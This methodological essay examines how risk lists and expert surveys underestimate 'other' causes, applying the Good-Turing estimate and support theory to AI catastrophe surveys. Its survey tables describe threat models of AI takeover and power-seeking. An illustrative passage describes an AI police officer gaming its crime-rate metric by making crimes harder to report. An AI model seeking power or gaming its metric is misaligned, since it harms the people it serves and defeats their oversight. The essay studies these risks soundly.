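A register of all failures, sorted by type, would allow a simple calculation called the Good–Turing estimate, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It gives the probability that the next failure will be of a type nobody has recorded before:

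chance of a new type ≈ number of types recorded exactly once ÷ total number of failures recorded

Suppose a register contains 200 incidents, and 14 types of failure appear in it exactly once. The estimate is 14/200, or 7%.

This works because each incident can be treated as new and compared with the other 199 in the register. Its type appears among them unless that type occurred only once, in which case the incident would have surprised anyone who had seen only the rest of the register. Repeating the comparison for all 200 incidents gives 14 surprises.

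The estimate is reliable only with many incidents. The Shuttle programme lost two crews in two different ways, so the formula gives 2/2, or 100%, which isn't informative. Even with 200 incidents, the 7% is approximate. If another ten types occurred exactly twice, the standard error would be about 3 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be 3% or 11%. An analyst can count more incidents by including near misses and minor faults, but then has to assume that new types are as common among disasters as among small incidents.

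The estimate also depends on how broadly the keeper of the register defines a type. If the types are so detailed that each of the 200 incidents gets its own, every type occurs once and the estimate is 100%. If the register has only a few broad headings, the estimate may be zero. The solution is the same as for Three Mile Island. The register's types should be about as broad as the categories on the list whose "other" line the analyst wants to check.

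Engineers also list failures that have never happened, so a failure type can be on their list but not in the register. If their list includes every type in the register, the chance that the next failure is missing from the list should be no higher than the Good–Turing estimate, apart from sampling error. Recording whether each incident's type was on the list beforehand gives a more direct measure. If 6 of the 200 incidents were of unlisted types, the engineers should have assigned about 3% to "other".

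All these calculations assume that each type of failure remains as likely as it was while the register was being filled. But engineers try hard to remove causes of failure once they appear. Benjamin and colleagues found that, as a result, the total probability of losing a launch vehicle typically halved after about 40 flights. If engineers completely removed every type in the register, the chance that the next failure would be of a new type would be 100%, not 7%, although failures of any kind might have become rare.

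Changes to a system can also introduce new dangers. Partway through the Shuttle programme, NASA stopped using Freon to apply foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a workplace safety directive. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the estimated chance of losing the crew rose by about 80%. A register of earlier flights would not have shown this danger.

The assumption is weakest for a technology whose abilities change quickly, and such change is also a problem for AI risk models built from listed pathways. A system that gains a new ability can fail in ways that were impossible when the earlier incidents happened. Repairs and new abilities both tend to raise the chance that the next failure is of a new type, so a Good–Turing estimate of that chance from past incidents will probably be too low.

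## Expert estimates of AI failure scenarios

Engineers can compare their lists of possible failures with the accidents that followed, but for AI catastrophes the only available figures are experts' opinions about scenarios that other experts have described.

### A 2020 survey with a line for "other"

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) is the clearest example of a list of AI failure scenarios with a catch-all. The survey was sent to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. That was more than two years before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures do not represent current opinion. The survey remains useful because it included an "other" option and the answers were published.

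Assuming an existential catastrophe due to AI, respondents estimated how likely it was that each of these scenarios had occurred:

| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | A single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes able to take over the world |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future |
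| "What failure looks like", part 1 | AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some of their influence |
| War | Developments in AI help to cause a war between humans that ends in catastrophe |
| Misuse | People deliberately use AI in a way that causes a catastrophe, outside such a war |
| Other | Anything else |

The first name comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and the next two from a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a commentary on the survey, illustrates part 1 with a robot police officer whose job is to reduce the crime rate and that does so by making crimes harder to report. Clarke and colleagues chose these five scenarios because they were the most prominent in earlier discussions.

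The median answers were 10% to 12.5% for the named scenarios and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other". According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median respondent put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 10%, and individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

The researchers disagreed about the scenarios too. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%. Respondents also had little confidence in their own figures. Their median rating was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds for a fair die).

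Some respondents described the scenarios they meant by "other". Most of these had no public write-up, and researchers had explored the rest less thoroughly than the five on the list. So part of "other" consisted of scenarios that some specialists could already name but the questionnaire left out, much like the starter motor missing from the students' tree.

Clarke and colleagues advised caution and said they would do many things differently in another survey. In 2023 a reader used the percentages to compare the importance of several research fields, and Clarke objected that the respondents had been very uncertain and that the scenarios overlapped.

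### Whether the answers added up to 100%

If every respondent had divided exactly 100% among the six lines, the means would also have totalled 100%, but the published means probably don't. One of the five named scenarios must have had a mean of 15% and another a mean of 18%, with the other three in between. Adding 25% for "other" gives a total of 103% to 112%. Rounding could account for the excess over 100%, but only if nearly every figure had been rounded up as far as possible.

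A comment by Clarke suggests why. The instructions told respondents not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so each mean may come from a different set of people. Suppose one person gives war 50% and everything else 50%, while a second person skips war and gives everything else 100%. Each person's estimates add up to 100%, but the means, 50% for war and 75% for everything else, add up to 125%.

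Scaling the six means to total 100% would only reduce "other" from 25% to about 22% to 24%. Correcting for how people handled the scenarios they skipped is harder. Someone who had never thought much about war might have ignored it, or might have added a few points to "other" to allow for it, in which case "other" would include scenarios that were on the list. The one-hour rule also makes little sense for "other", since nobody can spend an hour thinking about a scenario that hasn't occurred to them.

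The discussion published with *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* raised another problem, which is that the survey's definition of an AI catastrophe covered any that humanity could have avoided by developing, using or governing AI differently. Read literally, this includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI system would have prevented it. Such a war would belong under "other", because the "war" line covered only wars that would not have led to catastrophe without developments in AI. The survey's designers had meant to include such cases but admitted that the instructions should have made this clear. They guessed that most participants hadn't thought of them, although one respondent remembered being unsure what to do. Some of the 25% may therefore cover disasters that most readers wouldn't call AI catastrophes.

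### The largest category can still be too small

The researchers assigned "Other" a higher probability than any named scenario, which seems to count against the idea that experts underestimate catch-all options.

But a large catch-all can still be too small. "None of the above" was also the largest answer on the Stanford physicians' short list, yet it was too low by comparison with the longer list. Clarke and colleagues showed all the AI researchers the same list. Without a second group that saw a different list, we can't use the same check to tell whether 25% was too low or too high for scenarios outside the list.

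The high figure is some evidence against the most extreme form of the bias, in which people forget whatever they can't see. The free-text comments are too, since at least some respondents were thinking of particular scenarios when they filled in the last line. A pull toward equal shares can't explain the high figure, because an equal share of six lines is 16.7%, so the pull would have lowered an answer of 25%.

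According to Clarke and colleagues, almost all the listed scenarios except "Superintelligence" had become prominent only in the four years or so before 2020. A similar list drawn up in 2016 might well have named "Superintelligence" and left nearly everything else to "other". In 2020, "other" and the listed scenarios besides "Superintelligence" together received more than 80% of the probability. As a rough estimate, a respondent in 2016 with the same underlying beliefs should therefore have given "other" more than 80%.

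Probably nobody has done that, though there is only indirect evidence. In the survey, 69% of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. This would be expected if the scenario had once seemed more likely partly because so few alternatives had been named. Clarke and colleagues suggest something similar, that respondents may have come to think other scenarios would happen first. But respondents may also have changed their minds because they learned something, or may misremember their earlier beliefs. The published result also doesn't show how far the estimates fell.

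The 2020 list also soon proved incomplete. By the time Clarke and colleagues published the results in June 2021, Christiano and another researcher, Andrew Critch, had recently described further failure scenarios. Clarke and colleagues cited these as a sign that it was worth looking for more.

### Five averages near one sixth

The means for the five named scenarios range from 15% to 18%, close to an equal share of 16.7%. This could happen if the experts knew little and spread their probability evenly, or if they held strong but conflicting opinions that averaged out.

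Clarke and colleagues provide a useful comparison. They imagine respondents who split evenly into six camps, each completely certain of a different option. Every mean would then be 16.7%, although nobody had written anything close to that number. The average distance between the answers and their mean separates this case from one in which everyone gives equal shares:

| | Mean for each named scenario | Average distance from the mean |
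|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives equal shares | 16.7% | 0 points |
| Six camps, each certain of one option | 16.7% | about 28 points |
| The 2020 survey | 15% to 18% | 9 to 18 points |

The real respondents fall between the two extremes. Very few can have given equal shares, since 96% gave at least one scenario 10% or less. The median for each scenario was also well below 16.7%, so a typical respondent gave it a modest figure and a minority gave it a much larger one. Disagreement therefore explains much of the similarity between the means.

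A weaker pull toward equal shares could still have affected everyone. Someone who thinks a scenario is impossible will give it 5% if they are drawn 30% of the way toward an equal share. In the survey, 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less, so they cannot have been drawn more than 30% of the way. This limit does not apply to the other respondents.

The way the designers divided up the subject could also have affected the estimates. Three of the six lines described AI systems with the wrong goals. The median respondent's total for those three was 50%, the same as if all six lines had received equal shares. That may be a coincidence. The designers could have tested this by merging both parts of "What failure looks like" into one line for half the respondents and checking whether the total for misaligned AI was lower in that group.

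The averages also depend on who replied. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that policy researchers were somewhat more worried about war and misuse, while technical researchers were more worried about failures to control AI systems. Where one group gave roughly 10%, the other gave roughly 15%. A sample with more policy researchers would have produced a different ranking.

### Twenty-four risks and no "other" line

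Good data on scenarios remained scarce after 2020. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, notes that "we lack data on which safety arguments and scenarios experts find most plausible". It also found that many respondents knew little about basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least worried least about catastrophe. Such experts would have few unlisted scenarios to draw on when filling in an "other" line.

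The 2026 study by Saeri and colleagues compared many more risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their figures. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew something about, so 163 were eligible to judge the lack of transparency in AI systems, but only 34 to judge environmental harm.

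For each risk, the experts considered two futures. In one, governments and companies carry on as they are. In the other, they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. These are some of the average probabilities of catastrophic harm within five years:

| Risk | Carrying on as now | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
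| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI goals that conflict with human ones | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Saeri and colleagues took all 24 risks from the AI Risk Repository, an MIT-based collection of published AI risks. In describing their method, they mention no "other" category and no way for participants to add a risk. Experts could have raised an unlisted danger in their written comments, but it would not have had its own entry or probability.

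They chose this list partly because its designers meant it to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", meaning the categories don't overlap and leave nothing out. Saeri and colleagues don't claim it fully succeeds, and warn that some catastrophic scenarios don't fit neatly into one category.

The experts judged each risk separately, so the probability of an unlisted risk is left out of their estimates rather than shifted to the listed risks. Separate judgments can also make the listed figures too high, as they did for the physicians in Tel Aviv, and a reader can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

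Some of the categories are so broad that little could fall outside them. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, covers mass harm through misuse, misaligned goals or accident. If an unforeseen kind of AI accident killed a million people, it would probably count as "dangerous capabilities". As with Three Mile Island, the mistake would be too low an estimate for a listed category, not a missing category. Broad categories reduce the need for "other", but they also group many different routes under one general description, and support theory predicts that people will give those routes too little weight.

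One of the study's 24 risks also concerned the welfare of AI systems themselves, but the table experts used to rate severity had no column that directly covered harm to an AI system. Its ten kinds of harm included deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, and the instructions told experts to adapt the column on human rights. Their comments showed that they found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues left the results out of their main figures and caution that the low ratings don't mean the experts thought the risk unimportant.

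In a separate question, all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts. Overreliance on AI systems came eighth, though it ranked twentieth in the severity ratings. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily when people judge matters outside their own field, or that people may care about harms the severity scale doesn't capture. The twelve-place difference shows that the choice of question can affect the results, in addition to any effect of the missing "other" option.

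According to Saeri and colleagues, few earlier surveys compared different AI risks systematically. Most asked about AI as a whole. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, for instance, forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at about 3%. A single question like this covers every route to extinction but names none of them, so forecasters have to think of every route themselves.

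### What the AI Risk Repository can measure

Readers can use the Repository to compare one list with many others. The Repository was based on 43 existing classifications of AI risk when Saeri and colleagues chose their 24 categories. The version they cite in 2026 covers 74 frameworks and 1,725 risks.

That is an average of about 23 risks per framework, or 1.4% of all the entries. A typical list covers more than 1.4% of the known risks, because many entries describe the same danger in different words, and a single broad entry can cover dozens of narrow ones. The overlap is much greater at the level of the 24 categories. The Repository's compilers could place most of the 1,725 risks in one of these categories. How complete a list seems therefore depends heavily on how finely someone divides the risks, as it does with a register of engineering failures.

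A count of published risks also leaves out unpublished ones. Most of the scenarios that respondents described under "other" in 2020 had no public write-up, so even a complete collection of the literature at that time would not have included them. Comparing a list with the Repository can therefore show that the list omits a known risk, but not that the list is complete.

### Models that build a total from listed pathways

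Some analysts calculate the overall risk of a disaster from the probabilities of the steps that lead to it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) multiplies the probabilities of a series of premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. If all the premises hold, AI systems that seek power cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The paper describes these estimates as lower bounds, because such a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises are false.

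The same work mentions an opposite concern about long chains. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, their estimate will also be too low, and each extra premise will lower it further. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can reach at most 73% with three premises and 53% with six, even if all of them are certain.

Leaving an item off a list of ways to avoid disaster has the opposite effect, making disaster seem more likely than it is. Suppose an analyst names four independent ways in which humanity might survive advanced AI, gives each a 50% chance of failing, and multiplies these probabilities to get a 6.25% chance of catastrophe. If there is a fifth independent way with the same chance of failing, the correct figure is about 3.1%.

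*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) borrows its approach from nuclear power and aerospace. Its workbook guides an assessor through the features of an AI system, such as its capabilities, specialised knowledge and the tools it can use. For each feature, the assessor looks for ways it could lead to harm and traces them from the system out into society. This should turn up dangers that someone starting from a list of familiar disasters would miss, but it can also produce a very large number of scenarios.

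Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish risks that are well understood in theory but overlooked by the assessor from risks that nobody has recognised or understood. A single "other" line would combine the two. The pruning experiments measured how well people allow for the first kind. For the second, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend repeated assessment and "ample buffer" in the estimated risk. The workbook's summary combines the estimates for all the risks the assessor has examined, so an unexamined risk can affect it only through such a buffer.

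They use broad bands for likelihood and severity, often spanning a factor of ten, because exact probabilities would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Broad bands make the results less sensitive to modest omissions, but they also make those omissions harder to notice. If an assessor leaves out half the risk, and the calculated figure is equally likely to fall anywhere within a tenfold band on a logarithmic scale, the calculated and true risks will fall in the same band about 70% of the time.

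### A leak set to zero

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a more detailed approach, which they developed at SaferAI and applied to cyberattacks. They first combine types of attacker, target and method. Their example has 560 combinations, far too many to model, so they choose a smaller set, favouring attacks that have been common, discarding implausible ones and including some that AI might make newly possible. They then break each scenario into steps and estimate how much AI would increase the number of attacks, their chance of success and the damage.

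Where an attacker could complete a step in several independent ways, the usual formula has a place for the ones the analyst hasn't listed. Engineers call it the leak:

P(step succeeds) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that each listed route works. If each of the two routes has a 20% chance, the step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36% without a leak. A leak of 10%, the chance that an unlisted route works, raises this to 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 42.4%. The relative difference grows when an attack has several such steps. With four in a row, the chance of overall success is 1.7% without the leaks and 3.2% with them, nearly twice as high.

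Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero, which they say is for simplicity. They also say that the term is important and that they don't claim to have included every path. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states that an analyst can omit the probability of outcomes outside the specified catastrophe only by explicitly assuming that it is zero. Murray and colleagues state their assumption, so a reader can replace the zero with another number, but someone who sees only the final estimate of damage won't know about it.

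A list can omit whole scenarios as well as steps. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their selection leans toward attacks that have been common in the past. Experts had suggested that AI could bring together new attackers, targets and methods, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with an AI-powered computer worm. Murray and colleagues argue that such combinations probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the following 12 months. Their argument is reasonable for a field with a long record of ordinary attacks, though it is still an unmeasured judgment about the "other" category. It would be much harder to defend for loss of control over AI, another area where they hope to apply the method, because that area has no comparable history of common cases.

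Murray and colleagues also see a drawback in breaking a scenario into ever smaller steps. An expert who estimates whether an attacker will get into a network can draw on a general sense of how often this happens. If the analyst instead asks about a few specific routes, the estimate leaves out any others. They therefore stop splitting a step when choosing its parts would add more error than it removes. The experiments on support theory suggest that the broad question can also produce error, because people tend to underweight possibilities they have to think of themselves. The broad question is clearly safer when there are good data on how often the whole step succeeds, but without such data it's difficult to say which error is larger.

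Murray and colleagues tested whether an expert would notice mistakes in a model. They gave a cybersecurity specialist 12 probabilities to review, having falsified three of them and the reasons given for those three. The specialist objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the specialist only had to find errors in numbers they were shown. In the car study, people hardly noticed when large parts of the diagram were missing. A test closer to that study would remove a route from the model and see whether the specialist noticed.

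### Language models in place of experts

Murray and colleagues report that a single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and cybersecurity. Few such people exist, so the researchers also tried using a language model to make the estimates. They created profiles of five imaginary cybersecurity experts, had the language model answer as each one, and averaged the results.

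The researchers checked these estimates in several ways. The language model distinguished harder hacking tasks from easier ones, and it estimated a greater risk when an AI system could perform harder tasks. Its answers also changed in the right direction when they made the attacker more capable or the defences stronger. The pattern of its estimates was close to that of one of two groups of human experts.

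In the check closest to a test of consistency, Murray and colleagues described the same AI systems' abilities by their results on two sets of cybersecurity tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. If both sets measure the same ability, the estimated effect on an attacker's chance of success should be about the same for each. The two estimates were always within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the language model is internally consistent.

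None of these checks changed the list of possible routes or scenarios. A language model could give consistent answers about every listed step and still fail the pruning test. The test would be easier to run on a language model than on people, because researchers can give the same model the full list and the short list in separate sessions, so that it has no memory of the first answer, and repeat this hundreds of times. They could do the same with a list like Kauk's by adding an "other" line to the four causes of catastrophe and then removing one cause.

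Having a language model answer as several imaginary experts doesn't remove the problem. Human specialists may each know of a scenario that the others have missed, but the model's profiles all draw on the same training, so a scenario that it rarely generates will probably be missing from every answer.

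## How far the AI figures could be off

A researcher could test whether AI experts assign too little probability to "other" by showing two groups different lists of the same scenarios and comparing their answers. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, includes framing effects and anchoring among the limitations of expert surveys. But the closest experiments changed other features of the question. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) asked AI researchers one form of question that fixed a date and another that fixed a probability.

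Any correction to the AI figures is therefore a sensitivity calculation, not a measurement. It shows how the figures would change if AI experts made the same errors as people in other experiments.

### Correcting a reported 25%

The mean for "other" in the 2020 survey was 25%. Under support theory this is too low, because the label hides the scenarios it covers. The correction needs a value for w, the fraction of their support that hidden possibilities keep. The most suitable value comes from Redelmeier and colleagues' Stanford physicians, who were at least judging a case in their own field. On the short list, "none of the above" received 50% and the two named diagnoses received 50%. On the long list, the same possibilities received 69% and 31%. So

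w = (50 ÷ 50) ÷ (69 ÷ 31) = 1 ÷ 2.23 = 0.45

Applying this to the AI survey takes three steps:

- reported ratio of "other" to the named scenarios: 25 ÷ 75 = 0.333
- ratio without the discount: 0.333 ÷ 0.45 = 0.741
- corrected share for "other": 0.741 ÷ (1 + 0.741) = 42.6%, or about 43%

The five named scenarios now total about 57% instead of 75%. If each shrinks by the same proportion, a scenario reported at 15% falls to 15 × 57.4 ÷ 75 = 11.5%, and "Other" goes from 1.7 to 3.7 times as likely as that scenario.

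The survey's means added up to somewhat more than 100%, but this makes little difference. Scaling "other" down to between 22% and 24% before applying the correction gives a figure of 39% to 41%. The choice of w matters much more, since the mechanics' value of 0.35 gives 49% and the students' value of 0.19 gives 64%. Support theory doesn't specify which value to use. Brenner and Koehler point out that their proposed rules for such weights do not follow from the theory's core assumptions, so researchers have to measure the discount case by case.

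Shrinking every named scenario in proportion is also an approximation, and it doesn't fit the physicians' estimates very well. It would have cut gastroenteritis from 31% to 19% and ectopic pregnancy from 19% to 12%, but the physicians with the long list gave them 16% and about 15%. A vaguely described AI scenario might likewise lose more than 3.5 points, and a sharply defined one less.

The equal-share account gives a smaller correction. Rearranging its formula gives the belief behind an answer:

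belief = (answer − λ/n) ÷ (1 − λ)

The survey had six lines, so an equal share was 16.7%. With a λ of 0.3, the belief is (25 − 5) ÷ 0.7 = 28.6%, or about 29%. With a λ of 0.5, it is (25 − 8.3) ÷ 0.5 = 33.3%. Both values are illustrative, since nobody appears to have measured λ for AI experts. But the pull is common enough to take seriously. A project report on Grantome describes tests on students and web survey respondents that found partition dependence for most questions and most people.

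A λ of 0.5 is probably too high for the AI researchers, because it would keep every answer at 8.3% or above, and most of the researchers gave at least one scenario a lower probability than that.

The physicians' answers don't show which of the two theories is right, because equal shares can also explain them. The three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" took up four of the six lines on the long list and one of the three on the short list, so their equal shares would be 66.7% and 33.3%. The observed gap was 19 points rather than 33.3, which implies a λ of 0.57. On the AI survey, that value would raise an answer of 25% to 36%, but it would also rule out any answer below 9.5%.

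Applying both corrections in turn, from 25% to 29% and then to 47%, would count the pull toward equal shares twice, because the physicians' w of 0.45 already includes whatever pull affected them.

Both theories imply that a reported 25% should rise, by roughly 4 points under one and 18 under the other.

### Correcting a reported 5%

The two methods no longer agree when the reported figure is small. Suppose an expert gives "other" 5% on the same six-line list. Under support theory, the ratio 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053 becomes 0.053 ÷ 0.45 = 0.117, a share of 10.5%. The equal-share formula with a λ of 0.3 gives (5 − 5) ÷ 0.7 = 0%, which would mean the expert thinks the list is complete and wrote 5% only because there was a line to fill in.

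| Assumption | "Other" reported at 25% | Named scenario reported at 15% | "Other" reported at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount, w = 0.45 (physicians) | 43% | 11.5% | 10% |
| Discount, w = 0.35 (mechanics) | 49% | 10.2% | 13% |
| Discount, w = 0.19 (students) | 64% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Equal shares, λ = 0.3 (illustrative) | 29% | 14.3% | 0% |
| Equal shares, λ = 0.5 (illustrative) | 33% | 13.3% | impossible |

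The middle column assumes that "other" was reported at 25%. The last entry is impossible because someone with a λ of 0.5 would never write a number as low as 5%.

The two corrections point in opposite directions whenever the answer is below an equal share, which depends on the length of the list. On a list of 25 lines, an equal share is 4%. A reported 5% is above that, so a λ of 0.3 would raise it slightly, to 5.4%.

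The car study offers some evidence about which direction is right. All three groups with pruned trees gave "other" less than an equal share, so the equal-share formula would lower their answers. But compared with the full tree, their answers should have been much higher.

Those trees, however, were missing large branches. A 5% answer for "other" is probably much too low if the list leaves out something as important as a car's ignition system, but it could be about right or even too high if the list covers nearly everything. A reader can't tell from the number alone which kind of list the expert saw.

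### What happens to the overall risk

None of these corrections changes a total that the expert gave before seeing the breakdown. If the total is 10%, raising "other" from 25% to 43% of that total moves only 1.8 percentage points from the named scenarios to "other".

The order of questions matters because people try to be consistent with their earlier answers. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* (2016) reports that this order, and whether the questions appear on the same page, can affect the amount of bias. Someone who fills in a breakdown first may calculate the total from it, and any gaps in the list then carry over into the total.

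Recent surveys ask for the total risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median estimate was 10% if AI progresses rapidly up to 2030 and 2% if it progresses slowly.

Asking directly for the probability of a catastrophe avoids errors in the breakdown but can introduce others. The Grantome report notes that people asked whether something will happen tend to answer too close to 50%. If 50% gets a weight (λ) of only 0.1, an answer of 10% would reflect a belief of (10 − 5) ÷ 0.9 = 5.6%. Support theory suggests that answers could instead be too low, because the question names no specific routes to catastrophe.

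The same survey also shows how neglecting unnamed causes could inflate AI's share of the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of a catastrophe of this size from any cause and calculated the ratio of AI risk to total risk for each expert. In the rapid-progress case, the median expert attributed 67% to AI, which leaves 33% for nuclear war, pandemics and everything else. If the experts discounted those other causes as heavily as the physicians discounted unnamed diagnoses, correcting for this would lower AI's share to about 48%. That correction is probably too large, since few people who study catastrophes forget about nuclear war, although the physicians presumably also knew about the diagnoses they discounted, such as appendicitis.

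A bottom-up total omits any risk that the list leaves out. Suppose an analyst adds up the probabilities of the listed pathways, counts no catastrophe twice and gets 8%. If those pathways make up 70% of the risk, the full total is 8 ÷ 0.7 = 11.4%. The result depends heavily on the 70%, which is an assumption. An analyst who used the 2020 survey's uncorrected figure would assume that the listed pathways cover 75% of the risk and get 10.7%. With the corrected figure of 57%, the total would be 14%. The correction can therefore raise a bottom-up total by about a third, though it has no effect on a total given in advance.

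Multiplying the probabilities of a chain of steps can also make the total too low, even when nothing is missing. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* reports how superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, judged six premises that together lead to an existential catastrophe by 2070. Their median probabilities were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to about 0.2%. When they gave an overall estimate for all six being true, it was 1%, five times as high.

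Both figures describe the same event, so unlisted routes can't explain the difference. The forecasters may have been reluctant to give any premise an extreme probability, or may not have fully assumed the earlier premises when judging the later ones. Part of the gap may also come from using medians, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products. The superforecasters also answered a broader question. They put the chance of human-level AI by 2070 at 40% and, if that happens, the chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 at 6%. Multiplied, these give 2.4%. This question didn't require the six premises, but it also covered another 130 years, so the higher figure doesn't measure what the premises left out.

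Judging many scenarios separately can push a total the other way. The 24 averages that Saeri and colleagues collected are consistent with a wide range of overall risk. Suppose one person held all those beliefs. If the other risks happened only alongside the most likely one, the chance of at least one catastrophe could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for that risk alone. If the 18 risks with at least a 10% chance were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%.

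Another answer from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey suggests that the separate figures may be high. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave weapons and cyberattacks alone a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, defined as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The Institute's experts gave a 25% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2031. If that figure assumes that such an event happens by 2050, which they considered 62% likely, the chance by 2031 is about 16%.

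The comparison is imperfect, partly because catastrophic harm in Saeri and colleagues' study also included civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy and privacy. Their experts also rated only risks in their own areas, which the researchers suspect may especially worry them. So the higher figures could come from the choice of experts as much as from the separate questions.

### Do the laboratory results apply to AI experts?

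The comments in the 2020 survey are a good reason to doubt that the students' w of 0.19 applies to AI researchers, because a researcher who already has an unlisted scenario in mind is less likely to overlook it than a student who has never thought about starter motors. If AI researchers kept 80% of the support for hidden scenarios, the corrected figure for "other" would be only 29%. But knowing the alternatives hasn't protected other groups from bias, such as the basketball fans in Brenner and Koehler's study. Ding and Feldman cite a study in which researchers grouped job applicants by a characteristic such as nationality or university, and experienced human resources staff then chose a set of applicants that was more varied on that characteristic.

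Experts' estimates may also depend less than the public's on how the question is asked, because experts have thought about it before. In a survey of the public connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. In the discussion of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute that ran the tournament guessed that the question format affected the experts less, because most of them already had considered views.

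That is plausible for the overall risk of extinction, which specialists discuss constantly. It is less convincing for each scenario's share of that risk, since the 2020 respondents had little confidence in those figures. Being comfortable with odds and percentages also doesn't help anyone think of a missing scenario.

A more serious problem with the 43% figure is that the named categories may already cover most surprises. A form of misuse that nobody has imagined, for example, would still belong under "misuse". If respondents allowed for such surprises when they rated misuse, moving probability from misuse to "other" would count those surprises twice. If they rated only the kinds of misuse they could picture, their figure for misuse may be too low, and the correction would lower it further. The diagnoses in the Stanford study were much narrower, so this problem hardly arose there.

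The support theory correction works on ratios, so correcting the average answer gives a different result from correcting each answer and then averaging. Suppose half of the respondents gave "other" 7% and half gave it 43%. The mean is 25%, and the answers are 18 points from it on average, which matches the widest spread reported for any line in the 2020 survey. With a w of 0.45, the two answers become 14% and 63%, which average about 38%, whereas correcting the 25% mean gives 43%. The physicians' w also comes from averages, so their individual discounts may have been stronger than 0.45 suggests, which would offset some of the difference. Respondents who err in opposite directions could also produce a sensible mean, for example if one forgot every unlisted scenario and another wrote a large number out of general doubt.

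Cars break down often enough for someone to count the causes, so a garage's repair records could show whether 14% or 47% was closer to the truth for the missing branches. No comparable records exist for AI catastrophes, and this gap is the hardest to close. The 43% is therefore a prediction of what experts would write if a questionnaire named more of the scenarios now grouped under "other", not an estimate of how often catastrophes would come from outside the list. If the physicians with the long list overrated the diagnoses printed in front of them, the original 25% could be the better figure.

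However, the lack of frequencies is no reason to expect a smaller error. The mechanics were inconsistent even though they were asked about counts and had years of feedback from real repairs.

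## Asking experts to name more causes

Questionnaire designers can ask experts which scenarios they would put under "other" rather than guess. Someone who writes down "broken starter motor" before estimating why a car won't start has turned part of "other" into a named cause, and people give named causes more weight. How far this corrects the probabilities depends on which causes people name.

### Managers who added their own causes

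Dubé-Rioux and Russo tried this with hospitality managers in *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment* (1988). One branch of their fault tree had 12 causes, and the researchers removed six. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence*, which Russo co-wrote, very little of the removed causes' probability moved to "all other".

Managers also added their own causes to the tree, mostly short-term ones, which are easy to recall. Such additions can correct only part of the underestimate, because slower causes stay under "other", where people still give them too little weight.

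The invented figures from the first illustration show how much it matters which causes are added. On the short list, people gave scenario A 45%, B 30% and "other" 25%, when "other" should have received 50%. In support theory's terms, the possibilities under "other" kept a third of their weight. Now suppose that everyone recalls scenario C and lists it separately. C gets its full weight of 20, while the remaining possibilities, which deserve 30, still get only a third of that, or 10. The weights for A, B, C and "other" are then 30, 20, 20 and 10, which total 80, so C receives 25% and "other" 12.5%.

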